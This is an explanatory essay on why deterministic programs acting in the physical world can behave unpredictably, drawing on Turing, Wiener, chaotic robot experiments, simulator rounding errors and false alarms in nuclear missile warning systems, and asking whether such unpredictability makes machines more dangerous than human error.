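# Unpredictable behaviour of programmed machines in the physical world, compared with human error

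## The argument and its terms

A programmed machine, such as a washing machine, an autopilot or a driverless taxi, acts on its surroundings by following stored instructions. Programs are usually described as deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result. A machine may still behave in ways its makers did not expect, because it can encounter physical situations that nobody considered during design, and a small difference in such a situation can grow into a large difference in the outcome.

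Some people conclude that programmed machines are more dangerous than fallible human beings. Human error here means an act or omission that departs from what the person intended or the task required and that contributes to harm. People commit such errors constantly, but they also have a stake, meaning something to lose if the action goes wrong, such as life, liberty, livelihood or a clear conscience. A machine has no stake, so on this view nothing restrains it.

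The argument has five steps.

1. A program fixes one response to each combination of input and internal state. (Prediction)
2. The physical world supplies inputs that nobody listed when writing the program. (Prediction)
3. Nobody can therefore foresee everything the machine will do. (Prediction)
4. People make mistakes too, but they have a stake in the outcome, and the stake makes them hesitate and stop. (Danger)
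5. The machine is therefore the greater danger. (Danger)

Steps 1 to 3 make a claim about prediction, and steps 4 and 5 make a claim about danger that does not follow from it. Unpredictable behaviour can be harmless, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, and a highly predictable machine such as a bandsaw can cut off fingers. Showing that unpredictable behaviour is dangerous requires knowing how often it does harm, how much harm it does, and how a person would have managed in the same situation. Step 4 is meant to supply the comparison with people, but it is a claim about psychology, which computer science cannot settle.

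Turing (1950) observed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance. His example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause some further difficulty later. A street is an open environment, meaning one where nobody can list every possible situation before putting a machine to use. When the rules do not cover a situation, the driver uses judgement, while a program still does something definite because its instructions always produce some action, whether or not anybody had considered that case.

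Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, gives a modern version of the prediction claim in Mind Matters' *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI*. He argues that the greatest threat is a contingency the programmer did not anticipate, and that contingencies multiply exponentially as a system grows more complex. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. He recommends simple systems, programmers who know the field, and testing. He does not compare machines' error rates with people's, and his argument does not rely on the human stake.

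### Why a deterministic program can be unpredictable

A machine with fixed responses can still surprise people. Its behaviour is predictable only if someone with limited information and time could work it out in advance, and determinism does not guarantee that. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) sets out the difference between determinism and predictability. It replies to a view that computer scientists sometimes meet, that software is deterministic and so nobody can use statistics to reason about its failures.

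The argument begins with a single instruction, "add one to x". If x held the value A beforehand, it holds A + 1 afterwards, and every other variable keeps its value. If other variables could change in some unstated way, nobody would know the state of the memory after the instruction. When every instruction in a program fixes its result like this, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs determine a single path of states. Ladkin and colleagues call such a program "nominally deterministic".

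A pseudo-random number generator meets that definition and is unpredictable by design. It is a routine that takes a starting value and returns a number that looks random. The same starting value always produces the same number, so that programmers can repeat a test. Anyone could in principle work out the number by following the instructions with pencil and paper, but this would take far longer than running the routine, and no shortcut is available.

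By 1950, Turing had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He also noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same.

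A shortage of information has the same effect as a shortage of time. Ladkin and colleagues imagine a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room without draughts. Anyone who records the position, speed and spin of the die at release can compute which face will come up. A spectator who knows only the broad range of possible speeds and spins can only give each face a one in six chance, though the throw is the same. Prediction is harder still in a chaotic process, where tiny differences at the start grow exponentially at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent, so even a very good measurement soon stops being good enough. Like the spectator, the maker of a machine for the open road mostly knows only the broad range of conditions the machine may meet.

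Real computers fit the textbook definition only under conditions that few of them satisfy. Ladkin and colleagues give a partial list. The hardware must have no intermittent faults, such as those caused by heat or damp. The system must keep no lasting memory, which rules out databases. The software must have no race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Ladkin and colleagues blame race conditions for the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Any connected system must also be deterministic and have no memory, which excludes even a clock. No outside signal may interrupt a user's session at an arbitrary moment, which rules out live communication links.

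Some of these conditions are stricter than the definition at the head of this section requires. A machine with a database and a clock can still be deterministic if the database's contents count as part of the starting state and the clock reading counts as an input. But repeating or predicting a run then requires knowing every stored record, every clock tick and the timing of every signal. Ladkin and colleagues advise engineers to assume that, except in the very short term, something in the system or its surroundings has changed and that they will probably not know what. Step 1 of the argument is therefore an idealisation. Where it fails, prediction gets harder, so the failure does not weaken the claim about prediction.

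None of this puts a program's failures beyond measurement. Let I be the set of inputs on which a program can run, and let f(i) equal 1 if the program fails on input i and 0 if it succeeds. For any one input the answer is fixed. Chance enters because nobody knows which input will arrive next. If input i arrives with probability p(i), then

failure rate = Σ p(i) · f(i), summed over every i in I.

Suppose a program accepts a million different inputs and fails on ten of them. If all the inputs are equally likely, it fails once in 100,000 uses. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the inputs it receives, it fails once in 100 uses, with no change to the code. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its setting, and a rate measured in one city or season may not hold in another. Step 2 of the argument matters here, because nobody can write out I for an open environment, let alone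 p(i). Engineers have to estimate the sum from experience, which is a poor guide to inputs too rare to have appeared yet.

Turing distinguished two ways a machine can "fail". In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. In an error of conclusion, every part works but the output is false. A thermostat that hangs in sunlight and shuts off the heating in a cold house has made an error of conclusion. The prediction claim is mainly about errors of conclusion, which better wiring does not fix.

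### From Lovelace to Wiener

The oldest text in the debate dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

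In that sentence Lovelace denied that the engine could originate ideas. She did not promise that its users could foresee its workings, and was rather cautious about whether they could. At the end of Note D, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she described several sets of effects going on in the engine at once, independent of each other yet to some degree influencing each other. She thought that even tracing them out correctly involved the kind of difficulty that arises wherever conditions are very numerous and entangled.

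*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces how Lovelace's remark reached the makers of electronic computers through Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and computer pioneer. In November 1946 Hartree wrote to *The Times* objecting to the phrase "electronic brain" because, he said, the machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. He supported the point with Lovelace's words in a book of June 1949, and seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. Turing had been arguing with Hartree since 1946 about what the new machines meant. In his 1950 paper he named Hartree's position "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered it.

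Turing took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He blamed his own carelessness, saying that he had calculated too little to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage at one point would match the voltage at another, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over. Turing thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the belief that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

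Turing expected his critic to answer that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. Who deserves the credit hardly matters for safety, since a bystander is surprised either way. Still, the anecdote is modest evidence, because it shows only that surprises happen, and more careful calculation would have prevented these.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a kind of unpredictability that more careful calculation would not remove. In the universe as a whole, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital computer moves between definite, well-separated states, so reasonably accurate knowledge of its state now yields reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later. Turing drew the contrast to show that computers are easier to predict. But once an engineer connects a computer to cameras and wheels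 and exposes it to the weather, its inputs come from the physical world, where small differences can have large effects.

Turing's fuller answer to Hartree was that machines could learn. He proposed writing a simple program modelled on a child's mind and then educating it. The machine's teacher, he said, would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it, which made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He added that the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, since not knowing the mechanism makes prediction harder but not impossible.

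Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shifted the subject from surprise to danger. He had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He was more concerned that this belief reassured people that they could interfere at any time with a machine they had made.

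He argued that people may understand a machine's behaviour too late to prevent a disaster, because machines act far faster than people over their limited range. He granted that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they can never understand, but the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task. He compared this to driving a car that may already have run into a wall by the time the driver can react to what his senses tell him.

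Wiener was already writing about learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written one by one. His main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and continues playing with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. Arthur Samuel, the American computer scientist who did the checkers experiments, put the time at 8 or 10 hours. His program started with the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors whose proper weights nobody had specified.

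The prediction claim has therefore never depended on hand-written rules, so the fact that many present-day systems learn from data does not refute it. If anything, learning strengthens the claim, because nobody chose the final weights and the designer cannot find out what the program will do by recalling what he meant. Once the weights stop changing, a trained program is still deterministic, meaning that the same state and input give the same output, unless the designers have added a random element.

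Samuel disagreed with Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was discussing where a machine's purposes come from, but his program came to play better than he did, so he could hardly have known its best moves in advance, which is all that Wiener's thesis requires. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress. That judgement, based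 on two decades of evidence, concerns the danger of such machines and is compatible with the view that they surprise their makers.

Besides speed, Wiener worried that someone able to stop a machine may not know that it needs stopping. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. He also imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Events in this example happen slowly enough for a person to follow. The program follows its specification, the written statement of what it should do, but the specification does not match what the owner wanted. Wiener concluded that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

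Wiener did argue that machines are dangerous, but for a different reason from the one in step 4. He thought they were dangerous because people cannot follow what they are doing in time or lack the information to intervene, which would be equally true of a machine with a great deal to lose. He never claims in the article that people are safer because they have something to lose.

### Four yardsticks for "more dangerous"

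"More dangerous" can refer to how often things go wrong, how badly they go wrong, how many go wrong at once, or whether anyone can intervene. A machine may do better than a person on one of these measures and worse on another, which is one reason people who argue about whether machines are more dangerous often misunderstand each other.

Frequency is the number of failures in a given amount of the same work. A cook who forgets one loaf in fifty fails more often than an oven timer that fails once in a thousand bakes. The comparison is fair only if both handle the same kinds of loaves, because a failure rate depends on the inputs as well as on the cook or timer.

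Severity is the amount of harm that one failure does. Dropping a cup and leaving the gas on are both lapses of attention, but only the second can destroy the house. Wiener predicted in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), that automation would bring far heavier penalties for errors of foresight, because people's lack of power had until then protected them from the full effect of their folly. Doug Hill quotes the book in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017).

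The number of failures that happen together is easy to overlook because an average does not show it. Suppose that each of a town's thousand people independently oversleeps one day in a thousand. On a typical day, about one of them is late. If they all rely on the same alarm software instead, and it fails one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but everyone is late on the same morning, including the bus drivers and nurses. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many copies or parts fail together.

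A shared program can also spread a mistake about who is to blame. Ladkin and colleagues cite Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. For many years the Post Office apparently assumed that a postmaster who got a wrong result from Horizon was obviously at fault, which contributed to what some have described as the largest miscarriage of justice in British legal history. The Post Office could apply this assumption wherever Horizon was in use, whereas a bad assumption about one clerk harms only that clerk.

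Whether anyone can intervene depends on time and knowledge. Someone at home when a bath overflows hears the water and turns off the tap, but if the house is empty, the water comes through the ceiling. Technology and Society gives the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a case where people had too little time to intervene. Averages on the American stock exchanges fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, in a chain reaction that observers later blamed on computerised trading programs.

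The human stake in step 4 falls mostly under intervention. A person who hesitates is already on the spot and can stop the action before anyone else notices that something is wrong. Evidence is needed on how reliably people do this when they have something to lose, and on how often a machine has someone beside it who can stop it.

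## A simple robot in a walled arena

A small wheeled robot in an empty room is about the simplest case of a program acting in the physical world. Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, measured how quickly predictions of such a robot's path become unreliable. Ulrich Nehmzow was a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and Keith Walker a physicist at Point Loma Nazarene University in California.

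Nehmzow and Walker started from the idea that a robot's behaviour depends on its hardware, its program and its surroundings. They used the same Pioneer II mobile robot throughout and changed either its program or its surroundings. The robot drove around a square arena with smooth, light-coloured walls while an overhead camera logged its position every 250 milliseconds. One program made it follow the walls, and the other made it cross the arena and avoid obstacles as what they call an "active billiard ball". They then ran the billiard-ball program twice more, once with an obstruction in the centre of the arena and once with one off centre.

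| Program | Arena | Time recorded | Positions logged | Lyapunov exponent (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | Empty | 54 minutes | 13,041 | about 0.1 |
| Billiard ball | Empty | 109 minutes | 26,196 | about 0.3 |
| Billiard ball | Central obstruction | 125 minutes | 29,996 | about 0.3 |
| Billiard ball | Off-centre obstruction | 136 minutes | 32,794 | about 0.3 |

Changing the program tripled the exponent, while changing the arena hardly altered it.

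### How far ahead a forecast reaches

Suppose two copies of the robot run the same program and start a tiny distance d apart. If λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the gap between them after t seconds is roughly

gap = d · e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718. With λ = 0.3 per second, the gap grows by about 35 per cent every second and doubles every 2.3 seconds. With λ = 0.1 it takes about 7 seconds to double. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks.

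The exact definition averages this growth over a very long run. If E(k) is the gap at time step k, then

λ = the limit of (1/n) · Σ ln( E(k) / E(k−1) ), summed over steps 1 to n,

as n grows without limit and the starting gap shrinks towards zero. Dividing by the length of a step turns the result into a rate per second. A system has one exponent for each quantity that makes up its state, such as position or heading, and a single positive exponent makes it chaotic. Nehmzow and Walker computed the largest. They had only one robot, so they used a method that searches a long recording for moments when the robot was in nearly the same state, then measures how fast the stretches of path that follow drift apart.

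The exponent gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays within a stated error. Let d now be the error in measuring the robot's starting position, and D the largest error the forecaster will accept. The forecast expires when d has grown into D:

D = d · e^(λt), so ln(D/d) = λt, and therefore t = ln(D/d) / λ.

Suppose someone measures the robot's starting position to within 1 centimetre and wants a forecast accurate to within 1 metre. D/d is then 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The forecast lasts about 15 seconds for the billiard-ball program and about 46 seconds for wall following. Each tenfold improvement in the measurement adds less than 8 seconds to the billiard-ball forecast. Even measuring the starting position to the width of an atom would extend that forecast to only about 77 seconds.

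These figures are rough. One of Nehmzow and Walker's computations for the billiard-ball program settles at 0.27, which would lengthen the 15 seconds to 17. The formula also assumes a perfect model of the robot and no error except at the start. In practice, wheels slip and sensors misread throughout the run, so the real prediction horizon is probably shorter.

The exponential growth in separation also has to stop eventually, because the walls limit how far apart two robots in the same arena can get. For this reason, *Classical and quantum chaos in bean- and peanut-shaped billiards* (2025), a study of idealised balls on curved tables, takes the exponent only from the period before the separation levels off.

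### Program or surroundings?

Nehmzow and Walker concluded that the program influences a robot's behaviour far more than its surroundings do. They found this encouraging because the user controls the program but often can't control the surroundings. They wrote that the results "require further consolidation". They expected the two programs to keep their exponents of 0.1 and 0.3 in an arena of a different shape, but left that test for later. They used one robot, made one recording in each condition, and gave no margins of error.

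Ideal billiard balls behave differently, because the shape of the table determines whether their motion is regular or chaotic. Serendip Studio describes a demonstration in which balls followed regular paths on circular and elliptical tables but appeared to move chaotically on a stadium-shaped one. Motion on an empty square table is also regular, with an exponent of zero, but a round obstacle in the middle makes it chaotic. *Spinning Billiards and Chaos* (2025) reports that enlarging such an obstacle raised the share of bounces off its curved surface from about 15 to 50 per cent, and the exponent from about 0.13 to 0.47.

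Because Nehmzow and Walker's obstructions were cylinders, adding them to the arena would have raised an ideal ball's exponent from zero to a positive value. The robot's exponent was about 0.3 with or without them, so its sensitivity probably came from the way it turned at the walls, which depends on its program, sensors and motors.

A fixed turning rule can produce chaos without any random numbers. *Microorganism Billiards* (2015) models swimmers that always leave a wall at the same angle, however they arrived. Suppose one leaves the bottom wall of a square at a distance s from the corner ahead of it, at an angle θ to the wall. If θ is less than 45 degrees, it reaches the side wall at a height of s · tan θ. Two swimmers that start 1 millimetre apart arrive tan θ millimetres apart, which is less than 1 millimetre, so their paths converge. At steeper angles, the gap can widen on the same crossing.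 The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate, is about 0.12 per bounce at 52 degrees and 0.47 at 72 degrees in the same square.

Nehmzow and Walker describe the billiard-ball robot as moving "randomly", but they do not say whether the program drew random numbers or turned by a fixed rule when it sensed an obstacle. If it drew random numbers, they caused some of the divergence, and 0.3 does not measure only how the physical world magnifies small differences. Researchers can check for this by scrambling a recording to destroy any deterministic pattern, then seeing whether the scrambled version gives similar results. Da Rold (2017), in *Chaotic analysis of embodied and situated agents*, used such tests on small two-wheeled robots, but Nehmzow and Walker report none. The path is hard to forecast either way, but their experiment alone cannot show that a program without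 random numbers would have done the same.

Rañó's mathematical argument in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot* largely fills the gap. He analysed a controller with no random element, in which each of two sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. The more free space a sensor detects, the faster that wheel turns, so the robot steers towards open ground and slows down near obstacles. Rañó proved that the robot moves like a frictionless ball rolling in a hollow, which follows regular paths in some hollows and chaotic paths in others. A fixed program can therefore produce chaotic motion without any randomness.

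In Rañó's design the surroundings matter, because the layout of free space determines the shape of the hollow. When he put a square obstacle near the centre of a fenced arena with sides of 5.3 metres, the real robot circled it regularly for 27 laps. In *Chaotic Transitions in Wall Following Robots* (2009), Bullen and Ranjan studied simple agents that turn right when too close to a wall and left when too far away. Such an agent keeps a fixed distance from a flat wall, but its motion can become chaotic along wavy or cornered walls. It therefore looks doubtful that wall following would keep its exponent of 0.1 in other arenas, as Nehmzow and Walker hoped. A maker should not assume that a robot's prediction horizon measured in one building will hold in another.

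### Rounding errors, billiard balls and simulators

The best-known demonstration of this sensitivity came in 1961, when Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated one of his computer simulations of the weather. The numbers he entered differed very slightly from the originals because of rounding, and the same program produced quite different weather, as Highfield recounts in *The Problem with Digital Computers*.

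Physical collisions magnify errors in the same way. Suppose a billiard ball 6 centimetres wide rolls for one second and 60 centimetres between collisions. If it hits the next ball slightly off the intended point, its direction changes, and the error is roughly ten times larger by the following collision. The gravity of a 70-kilogram person standing a metre from the table shifts the ball by about two billionths of a metre in the first second. After seven collisions the shift has grown to about 2 centimetres, and soon afterwards the ball misses a target it would otherwise have hit. The British physicist Michael Berry published a well-known calculation of this kind in 1978, and writers usually quote his answer as about nine collisions.

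Engineers who cannot calculate a machine's path can still run it many times in a simulator, but simulators also have a limitation, which Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang investigated in 2019. Digital computers store only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/4 or 5/8 (University of Amsterdam, 2019). The three researchers studied the generalised Bernoulli map, a very simple chaotic system that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant, discards any whole part, and repeats.

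The computer's error is easy to see when the constant is 2. Starting from 5/8, doubling gives 1¼, and dropping the whole number leaves 1/4. The next steps give 1/2, then 1, which leaves 0, where the number stays. Almost every real number between 0 and 1 would never settle, but every fraction that the computer can store ends up at 0, and storing more digits only delays this.

The University of Amsterdam reports that the computer's predictions were totally wrong for some constants. For others they looked correct but were off by up to 15 per cent. The researchers concluded that double-precision numbers, which carry more digits, would not fix the problem.

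A simulated robot and a real one will behave differently once the prediction horizon has passed. Testers therefore usually run many simulations from slightly different starting points and rely on an average, such as the number of collisions per thousand runs. Highfield notes that the 2019 work casts doubt on these averages too. Repeating the test would not expose the error, because a deterministic simulator returns the same wrong answer each time. Coveney also warned that machine-learning systems trained on data from chaotic simulations might acquire "artificial stupidity".

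Nobody yet knows how much this matters for robot simulators. The Bernoulli map is far simpler than a robot, and the researchers called for more work on how often the problem causes trouble in practice. The problem should matter least where a machine's controller makes neighbouring paths converge, since the same corrections shrink rounding errors. The result is a good reason to check simulated averages against tests on real machines.

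### From an unforeseeable path to a dangerous one

Nehmzow and Walker's robot supports the claim about prediction, with the reservation about random numbers, but not the claim about danger. Nobody can predict where the robot will be after a few minutes, but everyone knows it will still be in the arena. Its unpredictability is bounded. Unpredictability is bounded when people can state in advance the limits within which the behaviour will fall, and unbounded when nobody can.

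Chaotic systems often have limits of this kind. Fromm explains in *On Engineering and Emergence* that their paths always stay near an attractor, the set of states towards which the system settles. Observers can forecast the motion over very short times and the average position over long ones, but not the exact state at times in between. Fromm's example is the weather, which people can predict well for tomorrow and roughly for each season, but poorly for the weeks between. He argues that engineering such systems makes sense only if designers can predict how much unpredictability to expect.

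Rañó showed that his ideal robot can never cross the edge of its workspace or hit an obstacle, even when its path is chaotic, because its speed falls to zero at every boundary. For a real robot, this guarantee depends on how closely the machine matches the equations. Real motors cannot turn arbitrarily slowly, so Rañó had to set a minimum turning speed for the robot when it came close to an obstacle.

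Designers can also calculate averages without knowing the path the robot will take. RoboStar models a robot that wanders at random over a rectangular grid, as a robot might when vacuuming a floor, sniffing for explosives or listening for survivors. The aim is to verify its behaviour in terms of probabilities. For example, a householder wants to know how long the vacuum cleaner will take to cover most of the floor, but doesn't need to know which corner it will reach first.

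Feedback helps in a different way, because a machine that keeps measuring its position does not need a long forecast. If the billiard-ball robot measures its position to within 1 centimetre every second, its error grows to only about 1.35 centimetres before the next measurement. A controller can also correct deviations. In the simplest case, it acts without delay and corrects each deviation at a rate k times its size. The gap then changes as e^((λ − k)t), so it shrinks whenever k is larger than λ. Engineers can check this with the Lyapunov exponent, which *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024) uses to measure whether a robot's neighbouring trajectories converge.

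Some designers use chaos deliberately. In *Self-organized adaptation of a simple neural circuit enables complex robot behaviour*, Steingrube, Timme and colleagues (2010) applied chaos control to a walking robot with 18 sensors. Chaos control uses small corrections to hold a chaotic system to one of the regular patterns it contains. Merali (2010) explains in *Robotic roach creates order from chaos* that a robot on rocky ground has to adapt its movements, and that programming each new gait separately is cumbersome.

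People rely on similar methods. A Plus Magazine article on why robots struggle to keep a ball bouncing on a racket describes how people find ways of hitting the ball for which small differences hardly matter. This means they do not have to judge its path so precisely.

The exponent does not measure harm. A robot vacuum cleaner and a forklift truck could both have an exponent of 0.3, but only the truck could crush someone. Harm depends on weight, speed and who is inside the arena. Nehmzow and Walker recorded positions, not accidents, so their experiment gives no failure rate. They ran one robot at a time, in a laboratory where somebody could presumably have picked it up or switched it off.

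Bounded behaviour can also be very dangerous. A railway signal that shows either red or green has only two outputs, but a wrong green can send one train into another. Safety therefore depends on limiting the consequences of the behaviour. The arena's walls do this, but in an open environment the designer has to find a substitute, such as a low top speed or a wide clear space around the machine, and show that it will hold in situations nobody has listed.

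Vehicles driven by people also take unpredictable paths. Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, estimates that nobody can predict the position of a vehicle in traffic much more than two minutes ahead. His reasons include drivers who are distracted, tense, sleepy or texting, and children playing in the street. If an unpredictable path were enough to make a machine dangerous, the same would be true of a human driver.

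Gershenson's answer to failed prediction is adaptation, the ability of a system to change its behaviour when something disturbs it. He proposes traffic lights that respond to the vehicles waiting rather than to a forecast of average flow, and reports that they cut waiting times by more than half. This result concerns delays, not accidents, but it shows that a system can do its job better without forecasting further ahead.

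### The halting problem and computational irreducibility

The halting problem is one of two ideas from the theory of computation that may seem to restore the link between unpredictability and danger. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

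The proof shows that no single method works for every program, but particular programs can still be analysed. For example, a program that counts down from ten and then ends will certainly stop. Engineers can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check, and they can refuse to use any program they have failed to verify.

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. Gershenson's example, rule 110, consists of a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and an eight-entry table that sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Gershenson writes that nobody can know the system's future state without running it. As with a pseudo-random number generator, a forecaster may know every cell exactly and still have to compute every step.

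Even so, some facts about rule 110 are easy to know in advance. Every cell will always hold either a 0 or a 1. Since each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its immediate neighbours, a change in one cell cannot affect another 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps. Irreducibility can make the details unpredictable without removing simple limits like these.

An engineer can impose the same kind of limit on a program that nobody can analyse. Suppose a robot's program calculates a speed, and a separate device reduces anything above half a metre per second to exactly that speed before passing it to the wheels. However strange the calculation, the wheels never receive a command to go faster. The device could still break, or half a metre per second could be too fast beside a staircase, so engineers have to test the device and inspect the staircase.

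## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

A laboratory robot is confined to its laboratory, but an error in a nuclear warning system could kill millions of people. The system has to recognise a nuclear missile attack, which has never happened, using signals from half the globe. People and machines have shared this work for more than sixty years, and records of false alarms often show who caught the mistake and how.

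*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the American system to the US Senate. Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars detected the missiles some minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the readings and sent the results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. An intercontinental missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

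Whenever the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference. If the threat still seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine ones and 69 about possible threats. Over those eighteen months, possible threats came up about twice a week, and four led to a threat assessment conference. As of October 1980, no threat had ever led to a missile attack conference.

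### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), near Thule in north-west Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960 and raised a false alarm of the highest level four days later. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official study for the US Air Defense Command, explains what happened.

The station's radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and where it would land. On 5 October the rising moon reflected the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, and NORAD's display went to alarm level five.

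An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from the edge of the radar's estimated range takes a thirtieth of a second. If a radar sends pulses less than two and a half seconds apart, its computer can treat the late echo of an old pulse as the prompt echo of a new one. This is probably why the moon, a quarter of a million miles away, appeared to be close.

According to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that some accounts describe a sense of panic, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent while bombers stood ready on the runways. It is hard to know how tense the moment was, because Ray was writing for the command whose staff had handled the alarm, and Time for a mass readership.

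The original plans for Thule included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms. A spending limit had postponed them, so in October 1960 the station had only its four search radars. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Each fix dealt with only one cause, however, and further alarms came from causes that nobody had allowed for, first vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and test equipment, then satellites and their fragments.

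### What a proof of correctness covers

In Turing's terms, the Thule alarm was an error of conclusion. The radar worked, and it detected a large object coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would have appeared. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness* with this case and used it to ask what computer scientists prove when they prove that a program is correct.

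Such a proof compares two descriptions, the program and its specification. Both rely on a model, a simplified picture of the world that includes some kinds of object and leaves out the rest. The proof therefore has the form

if the world is as the model describes it, the program does what the specification requires.

Nobody can prove that a model matches the world. A model consists of definitions, and logic can compare them only with other definitions. People can check a model against the world only by observation, which covers only situations that have already occurred.

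The air force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS, as Ray summarises it, called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. A program could have fully met that requirement and still reported the moon as an attack, because the requirement did not mention the moon. Smith argues that every model leaves things out, but actions take place in the full world, just as a floor has to carry a piano that the architect's drawing omits.

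Proofs can still rule out whole classes of programming mistake. People also rely on incomplete models, but those at NORAD in 1960 had an advantage because they could consider facts that were not inputs to the radar's computer. Smith mentions that international tension was fairly low, that the equipment was brand new, and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York at the time.

Engineers now treat this gap as a research problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as finding out whether a system meets a set of requirements. Engineers often cannot prove that a complex system does so, so they prove it for a model of the system or run many tests in a simulator. Leahy and colleagues write that the real world contains many "unknown unknowns", and that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment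 is inherently impossible. Designers then have to rely on what they expect could happen.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming that rate through real-world testing would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time. Engineers can instead specify the conditions a machine is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and hours, and keep it within them. Car makers call these conditions the operational design domain. A monitoring program can warn when the machine stops meeting its requirements, for instance because the brakes have weakened, but the warning does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier or stop altogether.

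Leahy and colleagues also call for methods to detect when a machine's model no longer matches its surroundings, and say existing monitors were not designed for this. They consider machines that could repeat their own verification as conditions change, but point out that someone would have to verify the software that does this.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

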